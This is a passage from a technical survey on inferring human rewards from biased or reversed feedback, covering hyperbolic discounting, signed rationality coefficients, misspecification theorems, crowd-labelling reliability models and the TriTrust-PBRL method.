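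A learner that assumes naive hyperbolic discounting, with the same β, assigns an 88% probability to Mia paying and an 88% probability to her then going home, which gives 78% for each month. Over ten months, this makes her behaviour more than 100 million times as probable as it is under the noise-only model with β = 2. The learner also reaches the opposite conclusion, that exercise is good for Mia by her own standards, because it has a benefit of 30 and a cost of 16. A machine using this model might help her get to the gym, whereas one using the noise-only model would cancel her membership.

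Mia's payments reveal her bias. Putting something off isn't evidence of bias in itself, because if a task is easier on some days than on others, someone with consistent preferences will also wait for an easy day and become less choosy as the deadline approaches. A sophisticated person's bias is harder to detect than Mia's, because they stay at home without paying, as someone who hates exercise would. A contract that costs 1 and obliges the signer to exercise would distinguish the two. The sophisticated person would sign, since the whole plan is worth 1 to them in advance, and the person who hates exercise would refuse.

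Evans and colleagues' method uses a sequence of actions to jointly infer a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias.

Even a correct model of the bias leaves some ambiguity. Someone who enjoys owning a membership (a reward of 1), mildly dislikes exercise (-1) and gets no benefit from it would make both of Mia's choices with the same probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly any environment that always comes to an end, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour from a hyperbolic discounter but a different best policy for someone who discounts consistently. This holds unless both discount the first step of delay equally. In Mia's case, the known price of the membership removes the ambiguity, because once the reward for joining is -1, only a cost of 16 and a benefit of 30 give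 the right probabilities.

### Why one coefficient is too coarse

Mia pays and then stays at home, which is the worst of her three options. Without discounting, it is worth -1, compared with 0 for going straight home and 13 for joining and exercising. A consistent minimiser would do the same, so a researcher who knew her reward and fitted a single coefficient to these choices would get a negative value. That coefficient would also predict that Mia prefers £5 to £10 and always orders the dish she likes least, but her mistake only affects choices in which the cost comes before the benefit.

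Other people may occasionally reverse their choices for no visible reason. Suppose a demonstrator has β = 2 three quarters of the time and β = -2 the rest of the time. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, they choose A 69% of the time, as does an ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.8. If the gap in value changes, the two demonstrators choose A at different rates.

| Gap between A and B | Reversed a quarter of the time | Boltzmann with β = 0.8 |
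|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 74% | 83% |
| 5 | 75% | 98% |

The first demonstrator never chooses A more than 75% of the time, however large the gap. A learner that assumes β = 0.8 will therefore infer a gap of about 1.4 when the true gap is 5, so it underestimates the gap in the choices that matter most.

A ceiling like this shows that the Boltzmann model is wrong, but not why, because someone who answers at random half the time produces the same shares. Offering three options with large gaps in reward would distinguish this person from the partly reversed demonstrator. The partly reversed demonstrator takes the best option 75% of the time, the worst 25% of the time, and the middle one almost never, while the random answerer takes the middle one about 17% of the time. Even then, the choices don't determine the sign of the reward, because flipping it along with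 the signs of the rationality coefficients gives the same choice probabilities.

Reversing a minority of choices can also change which option looks best. Suppose ten restaurants are worth 1 each and an eleventh is worth 0. When the demonstrator chooses well, they spread their visits over the ten good restaurants. When their choices are reversed, 42% of their visits go to the bad one. Overall, they visit the bad restaurant 12% of the time and each good one 9% of the time, so a learner that assumes a positive β ranks the bad restaurant first.

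If the sign can change freely from one choice to the next, the data provide almost no information about which option in each pair the demonstrator prefers. Each choice could be sincere or reversed, so n choices between separate pairs of options are consistent with up to 2ⁿ combinations of preferences, or about a million for twenty choices. The number is smaller when pairs share options. Comparing A, B and C with each other gives eight patterns of signs, but two are circular, which leaves six possible rankings.

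### Coefficients that depend on the situation

A rule about when the sign changes makes the problem manageable. Suppose Mia has one coefficient during the day and another late at night. If her goal is the same at both times, the learner can treat her as two demonstrators who share a goal, like Ana and Ben. Choices that she faces at both times then show whether the two coefficients have the same sign. If the signs differ, two explanations remain instead of 2ⁿ. Either she reverses her choices at night or she reverses them during the day.

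Some mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film before settling on thrillers. In the Boltzmann version of the model, the total error in their estimates of their own reward grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the total after T choices is at most √T, for example, the average error after 10,000 choices is at most 0.01. As the record grows, early reversals matter less to an algorithm that infers rewards by averaging over all of it. Mia's mistake needn't fade, because she already knows what exercise is worth and still puts it off.

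The rationality coefficient can also vary by feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't infer whether the person didn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, because the product of the laptop's reward weight and its coefficient is zero in both cases.

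The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation in demonstrations from simulated people who do or don't optimise the feature, then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In simulations with four features, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of them, and could request up to five more. When one feature was neglected, the robot recovered a better reward by asking about the suspected feature than by asking about random ones. This advantage varied more when two were neglected.

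The researchers then tested the explanations on 12 people with a real robot arm. Everyone knew all four goals from the start. On a scale where the range of true rewards among the test movements is 1, the learnt reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person what it had learnt. These effects are small. The robot also used separate coefficients for the new demonstrations only when it had given an explanation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the coefficients.

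This method can detect neglect but would probably miss a reversal. Its coefficients are never negative. A person who reliably moved the cup towards the laptop by mistake would also produce little variation, so the robot would have no reason to ask. Allowing negative coefficients would bring back the earlier ambiguity, with up to 16 sign patterns for four features.

### When a known bias is informative

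Biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than perfect behaviour, provided the learner knows the bias. Suppose the effort of exercise has a reward of −16 for Mia and her choices contain no noise. If she pays for the membership but stays at home, the learner can infer that the benefit of exercise is worth more than 27 to her and less than 32. If someone with consistent preferences joins and exercises, the learner can infer only that the benefit is worth more than 17 to them.

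In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested this idea with simulated demonstrators. They produced eight biases, including Boltzmann noise, by changing parts of the equation that defines the value of an action. For example, an optimistic demonstrator overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. The tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 possible reward functions. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward after demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 steps.

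With 30 steps and a correct model of the bias, seven of the eight biases led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour did when each was set to its most informative strength. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. At many other strengths, the biases made inference worse.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if the reward gave enough weight to speed. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of about 50% with the three-step driver, 44% with the five-step driver, and 25% with the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing.

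The benefit can disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann demonstrators with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a myopic person goes for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away, and the learner takes this as evidence that the distant reward isn't much better. Learners often did much better than the Boltzmann learner when they assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or one form of myopia when the demonstrator had another.

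None of these demonstrators had a negative coefficient. A reversal that the learner knows about neither helps nor hurts inference, since a demonstrator at β = -2 is as predictable as one at β = 2. The results are encouraging for biases that researchers can describe in advance, but the researchers gave the simulated learner its model of the bias. A learner that must infer both the bias and the reward from the same behaviour faces the problems that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

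### How a small modelling error can become a large one

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result in which it does and one in which it does not. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

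The negative result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

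In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their taste. People with θ near 1 prefer high numbers, and people with θ near 0 prefer low ones. The person picks 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 greatly overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this error hardly affects their behaviour overall, but it makes them the people most likely to pick exactly 1, so the learner infers the opposite of the person's actual taste.

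Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out such cases. Roughly, as θ increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. If the person and the model both satisfy this condition with a constant c, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the error in the model.

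The A/B example shows what this guarantee allows when β has the wrong sign. Let θ be the gap in value, with a true value of 1 and a possible range of -1 to 1, and let the learner assume β = 2. If the demonstrator has β = 1, the model error is 0.08, the bound on the squared error is 0.84, and the actual squared error is 0.25. If the demonstrator has β = -2, the condition still holds, but the model error is 1.52 and the bound is 7.3. The learner infers -1 instead of 1, which gives the largest possible squared error, 4. The guarantee permits this complete reversal because the modelling error is so large.

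The demonstrator whose choices are reversed a quarter of the time doesn't satisfy the condition. As the gap grows, their chance of choosing B levels off at 25% instead of continuing to fall, which breaks log-concavity once the gap exceeds about 0.27. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this demonstrator, even though their choices are closer to the model's predictions than the fully reversed demonstrator's choices are.

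In the experiments, the two kinds of error were steadily related. In three grid worlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go astray or gave too little weight to later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to play. Ten people also played the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played. But the learner only had to infer the position of the landing pad in this game. Every candidate reward favoured a safe landing, so the learner couldn't have concluded that the players wanted to crash.

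Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in an inferred reward by squared distance. If option A is better than option B by 0.01 and the learner infers that B is better by 0.01, the distance is tiny, but the learner will choose the wrong option. If A is better by 1 and the learner infers 2, the distance is much larger, but the learner will choose correctly. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real problems, and that it is unclear when log-concavity should hold.

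### Which wrong coefficients do no harm

Skalse and Abate look for the exact conditions under which a learner with a misspecified model still gets the right answer. For the Boltzmann model based on Q*, these conditions depend on what the learner needs to recover.

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly if and only if the demonstrator also follows that model, with a positive coefficient β. The learner can assume the wrong size for β, and β can even depend on the reward function, but it must be the same in every state. The same result holds for the soft Bellman model, in which demonstrators foresee their own noisy choices. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification.

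Finding the best policy is less demanding. The demonstrator can make any pattern of errors, as long as every action has some probability and the best action is the most likely one in every state. A coefficient that varies from state to state but stays positive therefore does no harm. The demonstrator who is reversed a quarter of the time also meets the condition when there are only two options, but not in the restaurant example, where the bad restaurant is the most popular. Mia doesn't meet it either, because she usually goes home after joining, when exercising is the best action.

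These conditions are exact, but real behaviour always differs slightly from any model. Skalse and Abate prove that if a behavioural model is continuous, a small change in behaviour can turn the inferred reward into its opposite. At β = 2, a demonstrator for whom A is better by 0.01 chooses A 50.5% of the time, and one for whom B is better by 0.01 chooses A 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred reward. They note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, and suggest assuming a minimum size. If the rewards for A and B differ by at least 1, a full reversal would require the share of choices for A to fall from at least 88% to at most 12%.

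For all three standard models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed results of actions, can leave the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Reward shaping explains why. Suppose a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.99 gets a bonus of 990 for entering a certain street and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Their behaviour wouldn't change, because the discounted penalty is also 990. With a discount factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so the street appears to be 10 better than it is. If two routes really differ by 1, this is enough to change which looks better. A learner can't tell from behaviour whether the bonus and penalty are there, so it must sometimes be wrong. These are worst cases, and a learner with good reason to rule out such large bonuses and penalties is much safer.

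The same sensitivity matters for people who discount hyperbolically, since no single discount factor describes them. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner knows how the person discounts, and leave the effect of assuming the wrong kind of discounting to future work. That effect can be serious, as in Mia's case, where assuming consistent discounting reverses the inferred value of exercise.

### What experiments with people can show

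The two human experiments described above don't show how common negative coefficients are, because neither could have found a person with one. Hong and colleagues combined their ten players' games and copied the resulting behaviour, without estimating a coefficient for each player. The robot-arm study set its coefficients in advance and allowed only values of zero or above.

To find someone with a negative coefficient, a study would need to know each person's reward independently, for example by paying them for certain choices. It would also need to allow negative estimates and collect a lot of data. Someone with β = 0.2 chooses A over B 55% of the time, but in a sample of 20 choices, they have a 25% chance of choosing B more often, which makes the estimated coefficient negative. With 500 choices, the chance falls to about 1%. In a large group of careless but well-meaning people, a short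 test would produce many negative estimates, and most of them would disappear on a second test.

The study would also have to include different kinds of choices. Someone who had misread a rating scale would have a negative coefficient only until they noticed, and Mia would have one only when the downside came before the benefit. Estimating separate coefficients for immediate and delayed rewards would distinguish her from someone who reverses every choice.

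## Estimating a signed reliability for each source of feedback

Researchers who pay online workers to label data have estimated negative coefficients since at least 2009, usually without knowing the correct labels. They use the workers' answers to estimate both the correct labels and each worker's reliability. Newer methods do the same for rewards, and most learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

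### Why comparisons are easier to correct

An annotator judges two finished clips, so the learner doesn't have to model how the annotator plans ahead, as it would for a demonstrator. A reversed comparison is also easy to correct. If Ben says clip Q is better than clip P, and the learner knows he gets comparisons backwards, it can swap his answer. A reversed demonstration is harder to correct, because if Ben drives home by the worst of 50 routes, the learner finds out which route to avoid but not which of the other 49 is best.

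*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) also gives practical reasons for using comparisons, which promise to be easier and faster to collect than ratings on a scale and on which annotators make fewer errors. But each comparison provides only one answer, while a demonstration records a choice at every step, so learners may need thousands of comparisons.

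### From error rates to negative coefficients

The idea of estimating reliability without knowing the true answers comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and counts how often each observer departs from them. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

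Ipeirotis (2011) recommended reversing a worker's systematic errors before calculating their error rate. In an example with four categories, a worker who labels at random has an expected cost of 0.75 per item, and one whose label "G" is right 99% of the time has an expected cost of about 0.02. A worker who used "P" when, and only when, the right label was "G" would have an expected cost of zero, because the learner could read each "P" as "G".

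*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) gives each labeller an expertise score that can be negative. In its model, GLAD, the log-odds of a correct label are the labeller's score multiplied by how easy the image is. A labeller with a large negative score can tell the two classes apart well but reports the opposite, out of malice or consistent misunderstanding.

They tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which online workers had labelled as genuine or merely social. GLAD agreed with expert coders on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added up to 750 simulated labels that were mostly reversed, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, while GLAD detected the reversed labellers and flipped their answers.

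GLAD has the same ambiguity as reward learning, because reversing every true answer and flipping the sign of every expertise score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A bell-curve prior over the scores, centred on 1, resolves the ambiguity. This prior makes a score of 1 7.4 times as likely as a score of -1, which builds in the assumption that most labellers are right more often than wrong.

Chen and colleagues applied this approach to comparisons. Their method, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options with β fixed at 1, by estimating the probability that each annotator agrees with the true preference. This probability is close to 1 for a good annotator, 0.5 for a spammer who clicks at random, and close to 0 for someone who is malicious or has misunderstood the task.

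In a simulation, 100 annotators made 4,000 comparisons between 100 objects. One version of Crowd-BT initially treated every annotator as fully reliable. Another started with a rough estimate of each annotator's quality, based on five pairs whose true order the researchers supplied. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ranked correctly.

| Average probability of agreeing with the truth | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone at first | Crowd-BT, with five known pairs |
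|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When Crowd-BT starts by assuming everyone is reliable, its first step is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so the Bradley-Terry column shows which way the crowd as a whole leans. In the second row, the crowd leaned slightly towards the truth, which was enough for Crowd-BT to identify who was reversed and reach 85% accuracy. In the third row, the crowd leaned the wrong way, and Crowd-BT amplified the error and got 89% of the pairs backwards. With five known pairs added, Crowd-BT instead produced the best result in the table. Chen and colleagues expect bad majorities to be rare in practice.

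### A chance of flipping or a negative coefficient

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, describe reversal differently. Write ΔR for the reward of the first clip minus the reward of the second. In Crowd-BT, annotator k follows the ordinary model with probability q and gives the opposite answer otherwise, so the probability of preferring the first clip is

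qσ(ΔR) + (1 - q)σ(-ΔR).

Jin and colleagues instead put a signed coefficient inside the logistic function:

σ(α_kΔR).

Suppose two annotators each choose the better clip 38% of the time when the gap is 1. The first has q = 0.25 and the second has α = -0.47. When the gap is 5, the first chooses the better clip 25% of the time and the second does so 9% of the time. A flipping probability therefore suits someone who sometimes presses the wrong button, however obvious the answer, while a negative coefficient suits someone who has misread the question but answers it carefully, and so is wrong most often on the easiest pairs.

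Jin and colleagues prefer the coefficient because it also works when people rank more than two items at once. In their simulations with comparisons, the choice made little difference. Nine annotators, three of them reversed, compared 20 items. Jin and colleagues scored each method by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the estimated order matches the true one, 0 when the two are unrelated and -1 when the estimated order is the reverse of the true one. With plentiful data and mostly inconsistent annotators, Crowd-BT and the signed model both scored 0.85, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.44.

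With sparse data, some runs seem to have reversed the whole ranking. In one setting, the signed model averaged 0.81 without reversed annotators and 0.71 with them, and the standard deviation across 100 runs rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Reversing the correct ranking in about six of the 100 runs would produce almost exactly this average and standard deviation.

Jin and colleagues recognise that flipping all the signs reverses the ranking without changing the fit. They start every coefficient at 1, and point out that this assumes most annotators are trustworthy. Their proof that the algorithm converges also requires starting values close to the true ones, so these must already have the right sign.

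The later paper *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) fits a similar model. It shows that when several trainers share the same utilities, the ratios between their rationality coefficients can be estimated from their choices without calibration data.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add an auxiliary random variable to each comparison, which gives the logistic likelihood a simpler, Gaussian form. This lets them prove that their algorithm converges, and in their experiments it was strongly robust to spammers and adversarial workers. Neither model alone determines the overall sign.

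### How TriTrust-PBRL learns whom to trust

Crowd-ranking methods score each item on a fixed list, but a robot needs a reward function that also covers behaviour nobody has judged yet. In preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL), the learner fits a reward to some comparisons, trains a policy on that reward, and collects comparisons of the policy's behaviour. An early mistake about the reward can therefore affect which clips annotators see later.

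Hosseini and colleagues designed TriTrust-PBRL for this setting. The method can trust an annotator, ignore them or flip their answers, and its name refers to these three options. It uses the signed model σ(α_kΔR) and represents the reward with a neural network. The "trust value" α_k is the learner's estimate of annotator k's rationality coefficient.

The learner adjusts the reward and the trust values together by gradient descent. Let y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first clip and 0 if they prefer the second. Each comparison changes the annotator's trust value in proportion to

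(y - σ(α_kΔR))ΔR.

Trust in an annotator rises when they pick the clip that the current reward ranks higher, and falls when they pick the other one. If α_k and ΔR are both 1, agreement raises trust by 0.27 units and disagreement lowers it by 0.73. Someone who answers at random agrees half the time, so trust in them falls on average until it reaches zero, where the two changes cancel out. A reversed annotator disagrees more than half the time, so trust in them keeps falling and becomes negative.

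This formula measures agreement with the current reward estimate, which may be wrong. If that estimate has the wrong sign, the formula lowers the estimated reliability of aligned annotators and raises that of reversed ones.

Four further details make the method work in practice.

- Normalisation. The learner applies the tanh function to each trust value, which keeps it between -1 and 1, then divides by the largest absolute value in the group. At least one annotator therefore always has a normalised trust of 1 or -1. The raw values start at 0.01, so without this step the reward would barely move at first.
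- Confidence weights. Each annotator's part of the reward loss has a weight proportional to the size of their trust, regardless of its sign. Trust already scales their influence once, so an annotator with half as much trust as another has about a quarter of the influence.
- Separate updates. The learner holds trust fixed while calculating the change in the reward, and holds the reward fixed while calculating the change in trust. Otherwise it could reduce its loss by lowering the weight of annotators it predicts badly, without improving the reward.
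- A zero starting reward. The last layer of the reward network starts at zero, so every clip initially has the same reward.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose the reward of a clip is θ times the distance a robot covers, and the true θ is positive. Four people each judge a different pair of clips, and in every pair the robot covers one metre more in the first clip than in the second. Ana, Cleo and Eli, who are aligned, prefer the first clip, and Ben, who is reversed, prefers the second. The learner starts with θ = 0 and a raw trust of 0.01 for everyone. It uses a step size of 1 for θ and 0.005 for trust.

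In the first update, all four annotators have a normalised trust of 1 and ΔR is 0, so the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. Each aligned annotator pushes θ up by 0.5, and Ben pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is (3 × 0.5 - 0.5) / 4 = 0.25, which becomes the new θ. Trust doesn't change, because its gradient has ΔR as a factor, which is still 0.

In the second update, the model gives each annotator a 56% probability of preferring the first clip. The three aligned annotators each push θ up by 0.44, Ben pushes it down by 0.56, and θ rises to 0.44. The annotators' trust values also start to differ, with the raw value rising to 0.024 for each aligned annotator and falling to -0.008 for Ben. After normalisation, these values are 1 and -0.32.

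| | Ana, Cleo and Eli (each) | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Push on θ in the first update | +0.50 | -0.50 |
| Normalised trust after the first update | 1 | 1 |
| Push on θ in the second update | +0.44 | -0.56 |
| Normalised trust after the second update | 1 | -0.32 |
| Push on θ in the third update | +0.47 | +0.06 |

By the third update, the learner treats Ben's answer as evidence for the opposite preference, so his choice of the shorter distance raises θ. The increase is small because the learner's trust value for Ben is still close to zero.

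### The first update as a vote

All the annotators start with the same trust and the reward starts at zero, so the first update is in effect a majority vote on the sign of the reward. Here the vote was three to one, which made θ positive. If three of the four annotators had been reversed, θ would have become -0.25, the learner would have given Ana a negative trust value, and every later step would have mirrored the corresponding one in the table.

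For the result to be correct, aligned annotators must outnumber reversed ones, a condition Hosseini and colleagues call a reliable majority. Strictly, though, the vote is over comparisons rather than people, so one consistent reversed annotator can outvote three careless aligned ones, as in the earlier example of pooled demonstrations.

### Tests with simulated annotators

Hosseini and colleagues first tested the method without a robot, on 500 artificial trajectories of 50 steps with 16 random features at each step. Each annotator compared 256 pairs from a separate group of trajectories. Aligned, random and reversed annotators had coefficients of 1, 0 and -1. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learnt reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. They repeated each test with 200 random seeds and compared the zero starting reward with a large random one.

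| Four annotators | Correct, zero start | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 aligned, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 aligned, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 aligned, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With the zero start, the majority determined the sign every time. With three aligned annotators and one reversed, the average normalised trust was 0.84 for the aligned annotators and -0.84 for the reversed one. The random annotator's trust ended close to zero.

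A large random start gives the clips an arbitrary ranking before anyone has voted. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the learner then assigns positive reliability to the annotators who happen to agree with that ranking. But this alone should produce the right sign about half the time, and the method did so only 18% or 36% of the time. It also doesn't explain why the method did better when most annotators were reversed.

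The starting trust values probably explain both results. No annotator's answers match an arbitrary ranking well, so all four lose trust at first. In the large random start, the typical reward gap was 1.4. With the step sizes in these tests, that gap lowers each raw trust value by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 in the first update, from 0.01 to below zero. The learner then treats every annotator's answers as reversed, so an aligned majority leads it to the wrong reward and a reversed majority leads it to the right one.

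With a typical gap of 0.5, trust falls by less than 0.01 in the first update and stays positive. Consistent with this, when the researchers tested other starting sizes, the method was correct in at least 92% of runs with an aligned majority for gaps of up to 0.5, about what an ordinary network starts with. With a gap of 6, it was correct in 16% of runs with three aligned annotators and one reversed, and in 81.5% of runs with one aligned and three reversed. The zero start is therefore safe, but a moderately small random start would do nearly as well.

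The researchers also tried all 66 possible mixtures of ten aligned, random and reversed annotators. With a zero start, the method averaged about 99% correct when aligned annotators outnumbered reversed ones, did no better than chance when the two groups were equal, and usually chose the reversed reward when reversed annotators outnumbered aligned ones. Random annotators mattered little unless the numbers of aligned and reversed annotators were close, so the method can choose the correct reward even when aligned annotators aren't a majority. With a large random start, it averaged only about 57% correct even when aligned annotators outnumbered reversed ones.

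Further tests varied the reversed annotator in the group of four. In some, the annotator had a weaker coefficient of -0.5 or -0.25. In others, the annotator was reversed at random on a quarter or half of the comparisons. When started from zero, the method found the correct sign in every run. It gave the weakly reversed annotators smaller negative trust values, roughly in proportion to their coefficients.

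The annotator who was reversed half the time got a trust value near zero, and the one who was reversed a quarter of the time got a slightly positive value. A single coefficient reflects only whether someone's answers are aligned or reversed on average, so the method can't recover the reversed answers of a person who is usually right. None of the reversed annotators in these tests was more consistent than the aligned ones, so the tests don't cover the case where one consistent reversed annotator outweighs several careless aligned ones.

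### Training simulated robots

In the next tests, Hosseini and colleagues used TriTrust-PBRL to train simulated robots and compared it with three other methods that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE, on which TriTrust-PBRL is built, gives every comparison equal weight. RIME tries to filter out individual comparisons that look wrong, and MCP mixes comparisons together to reduce the effect of wrong ones. They also trained a robot directly on the true reward, to show the best result the other methods could be expected to reach.

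Three aligned annotators and one reversed annotator judged separate pairs of clips. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for the robot trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and the success rates of PEBBLE and MCP stayed close to zero. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL got a return of about 800, and the other three methods got at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also did well at opening a door, where PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply.

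PEBBLE fails more severely than simple pooling would predict. If all four annotators had judged the same pairs, they would have chosen the better clip 62% of the time at a gap of 1, enough to recover the right order with unlimited data. But in these tests, nobody else judged the reversed annotator's clips, so no majority could correct those answers directly. The data were also limited, and a badly trained robot produces clips that give the learner little information about success.

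When the researchers replaced the reversed annotator with a random one, all the methods learned to sweep and the differences between them shrank. The comparison with a reversed annotator is somewhat unfair to RIME and MCP because, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, both are meant for scattered errors, not for one person who is consistently wrong.

In a walking task, the robot earned a reward of 533 with 500 comparisons from two aligned annotators, two random ones and one reversed one. When a third random annotator replaced the reversed one, the reward fell to 263. The reversed annotator was more useful because the learner can flip that annotator's answers and use them, but can learn nothing from random answers.

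The size of the benefit is uncertain. Across four such pairs of groups, the average gain was 98 with 500 comparisons and 36 with 1,000, and it had disappeared by 3,000. Most of the gain at 500 comparisons came from the pair with scores of 533 and 263, and the other three pairs gained only about 40 on average. In one of the four pairs, the group with the reversed annotator did no better. Each result is an average of only five runs.

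On the same walking task, with two aligned, two random and one reversed annotator, TriTrust-PBRL levelled off at a return of about 950. A version with a flipping probability for each annotator reached about 850, then fell to roughly 700 near the end of training. The flipping model can describe these annotators exactly, using probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for coefficients of 1, 0 and -1. The difference must therefore come from how the two versions train, and it isn't evidence that signed coefficients describe people better. Without the confidence weights, TriTrust-PBRL reached only about 550, because the two random annotators had too much influence.

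### Real annotators

Hosseini and colleagues simulated all their annotators using the same formula that the learner assumed. Tests of the earlier crowd models on real people show smaller benefits. Chen and colleagues collected 12,728 comparisons from 624 workers, who judged which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT ranked 69.8% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the Bradley-Terry model. Jin and colleagues asked 199 workers to compare the populations of 15 countries. The Bradley-Terry model ordered 92 of the 105 pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93 and the signed model 94.

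Both methods also give less weight to careless workers, so even these small gains don't show that any workers were reversed. The reading-level workers made only about 20 comparisons each, so some estimates can be negative by chance, and the learner would then flip answers that were mostly correct.

A person's feedback may also be reversed on some things and not others. For example, someone may consistently misjudge long clips but judge short ones well. TriTrust-PBRL gives this person one trust value, so it must either flip their good answers or accept their bad ones. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces β with a function of the state, which could describe such a person, but it reports only limited preliminary results.

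Disagreement about goals is a more serious problem. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common methods of filtering annotators on subjective tasks. These methods assume each question has one right answer, and often removed annotators who disagreed. A signed model can be even worse for dissenters. Suppose three people want a delivery robot to move quickly and a fourth, who walks with a stick, wants it to move slowly. A filter would ignore the fourth person. TriTrust-PBRL would give that person a negative trust value and count each request for a slower robot as a vote for a faster one.

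Varied comparisons can expose such a difference in goals, but only if they overlap or the reward has a simple form. In the tests without a robot, the annotators' comparisons didn't overlap, but the learner knew the form of the reward and had to estimate only 16 numbers. Each annotator's 256 comparisons contained a lot of information about all 16. The robot tests used a far more flexible network, so the form of the reward didn't ensure that a difference in goals would be exposed.

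The learnt trust values also can't show whether the majority is reversed. With one aligned annotator and three reversed ones, the learner trusts the three reversed annotators and flips the fourth's feedback, which gives the same pattern of three trusted and one flipped as when three are aligned. Annotators who make independent mistakes are unlikely to form a reversed majority, but a shared cause could easily produce one. If a form labels its buttons the wrong way round, almost everyone who uses it will be reversed, and recruiting more people to fill it in will enlarge the reversed majority.

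## Methods that limit how wrong a demonstrator can be

A learner that flips an annotator's answers can do harm if the annotator simply wants something different. Two other approaches learn from imperfect demonstrators without flipping anything. IRLEED estimates how noisy and how biased each demonstrator is, but keeps every rationality coefficient at or above zero. Feasible-set methods start from a limit on how much reward each demonstrator gives up, and keep every reward function consistent with all the limits.

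### Separating noise from bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani designed IRLEED (Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators) for groups whose members differ in skill. In their model, demonstrator i acts on a perceived reward

r_i = (θ + ε_i)·f,

where f is the vector of features, θ holds the weights of the true reward that everyone shares, and ε_i is that person's own deviation from them. The person then follows the soft Bellman model with a coefficient β_i of at least zero. A taxi driver who overestimates the time lost on left turns has a deviation on that feature, while one who often misses the right exit has a low β_i.

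The likelihood depends on these quantities only through the product β_i(θ + ε_i), which makes its slopes easy to find. Write Δ_i for demonstrator i's observed average features minus the averages the model predicts. The learner climbs the likelihood using three gradients:

- β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + … for the shared weights θ
- β_iΔ_i for the deviation ε_i
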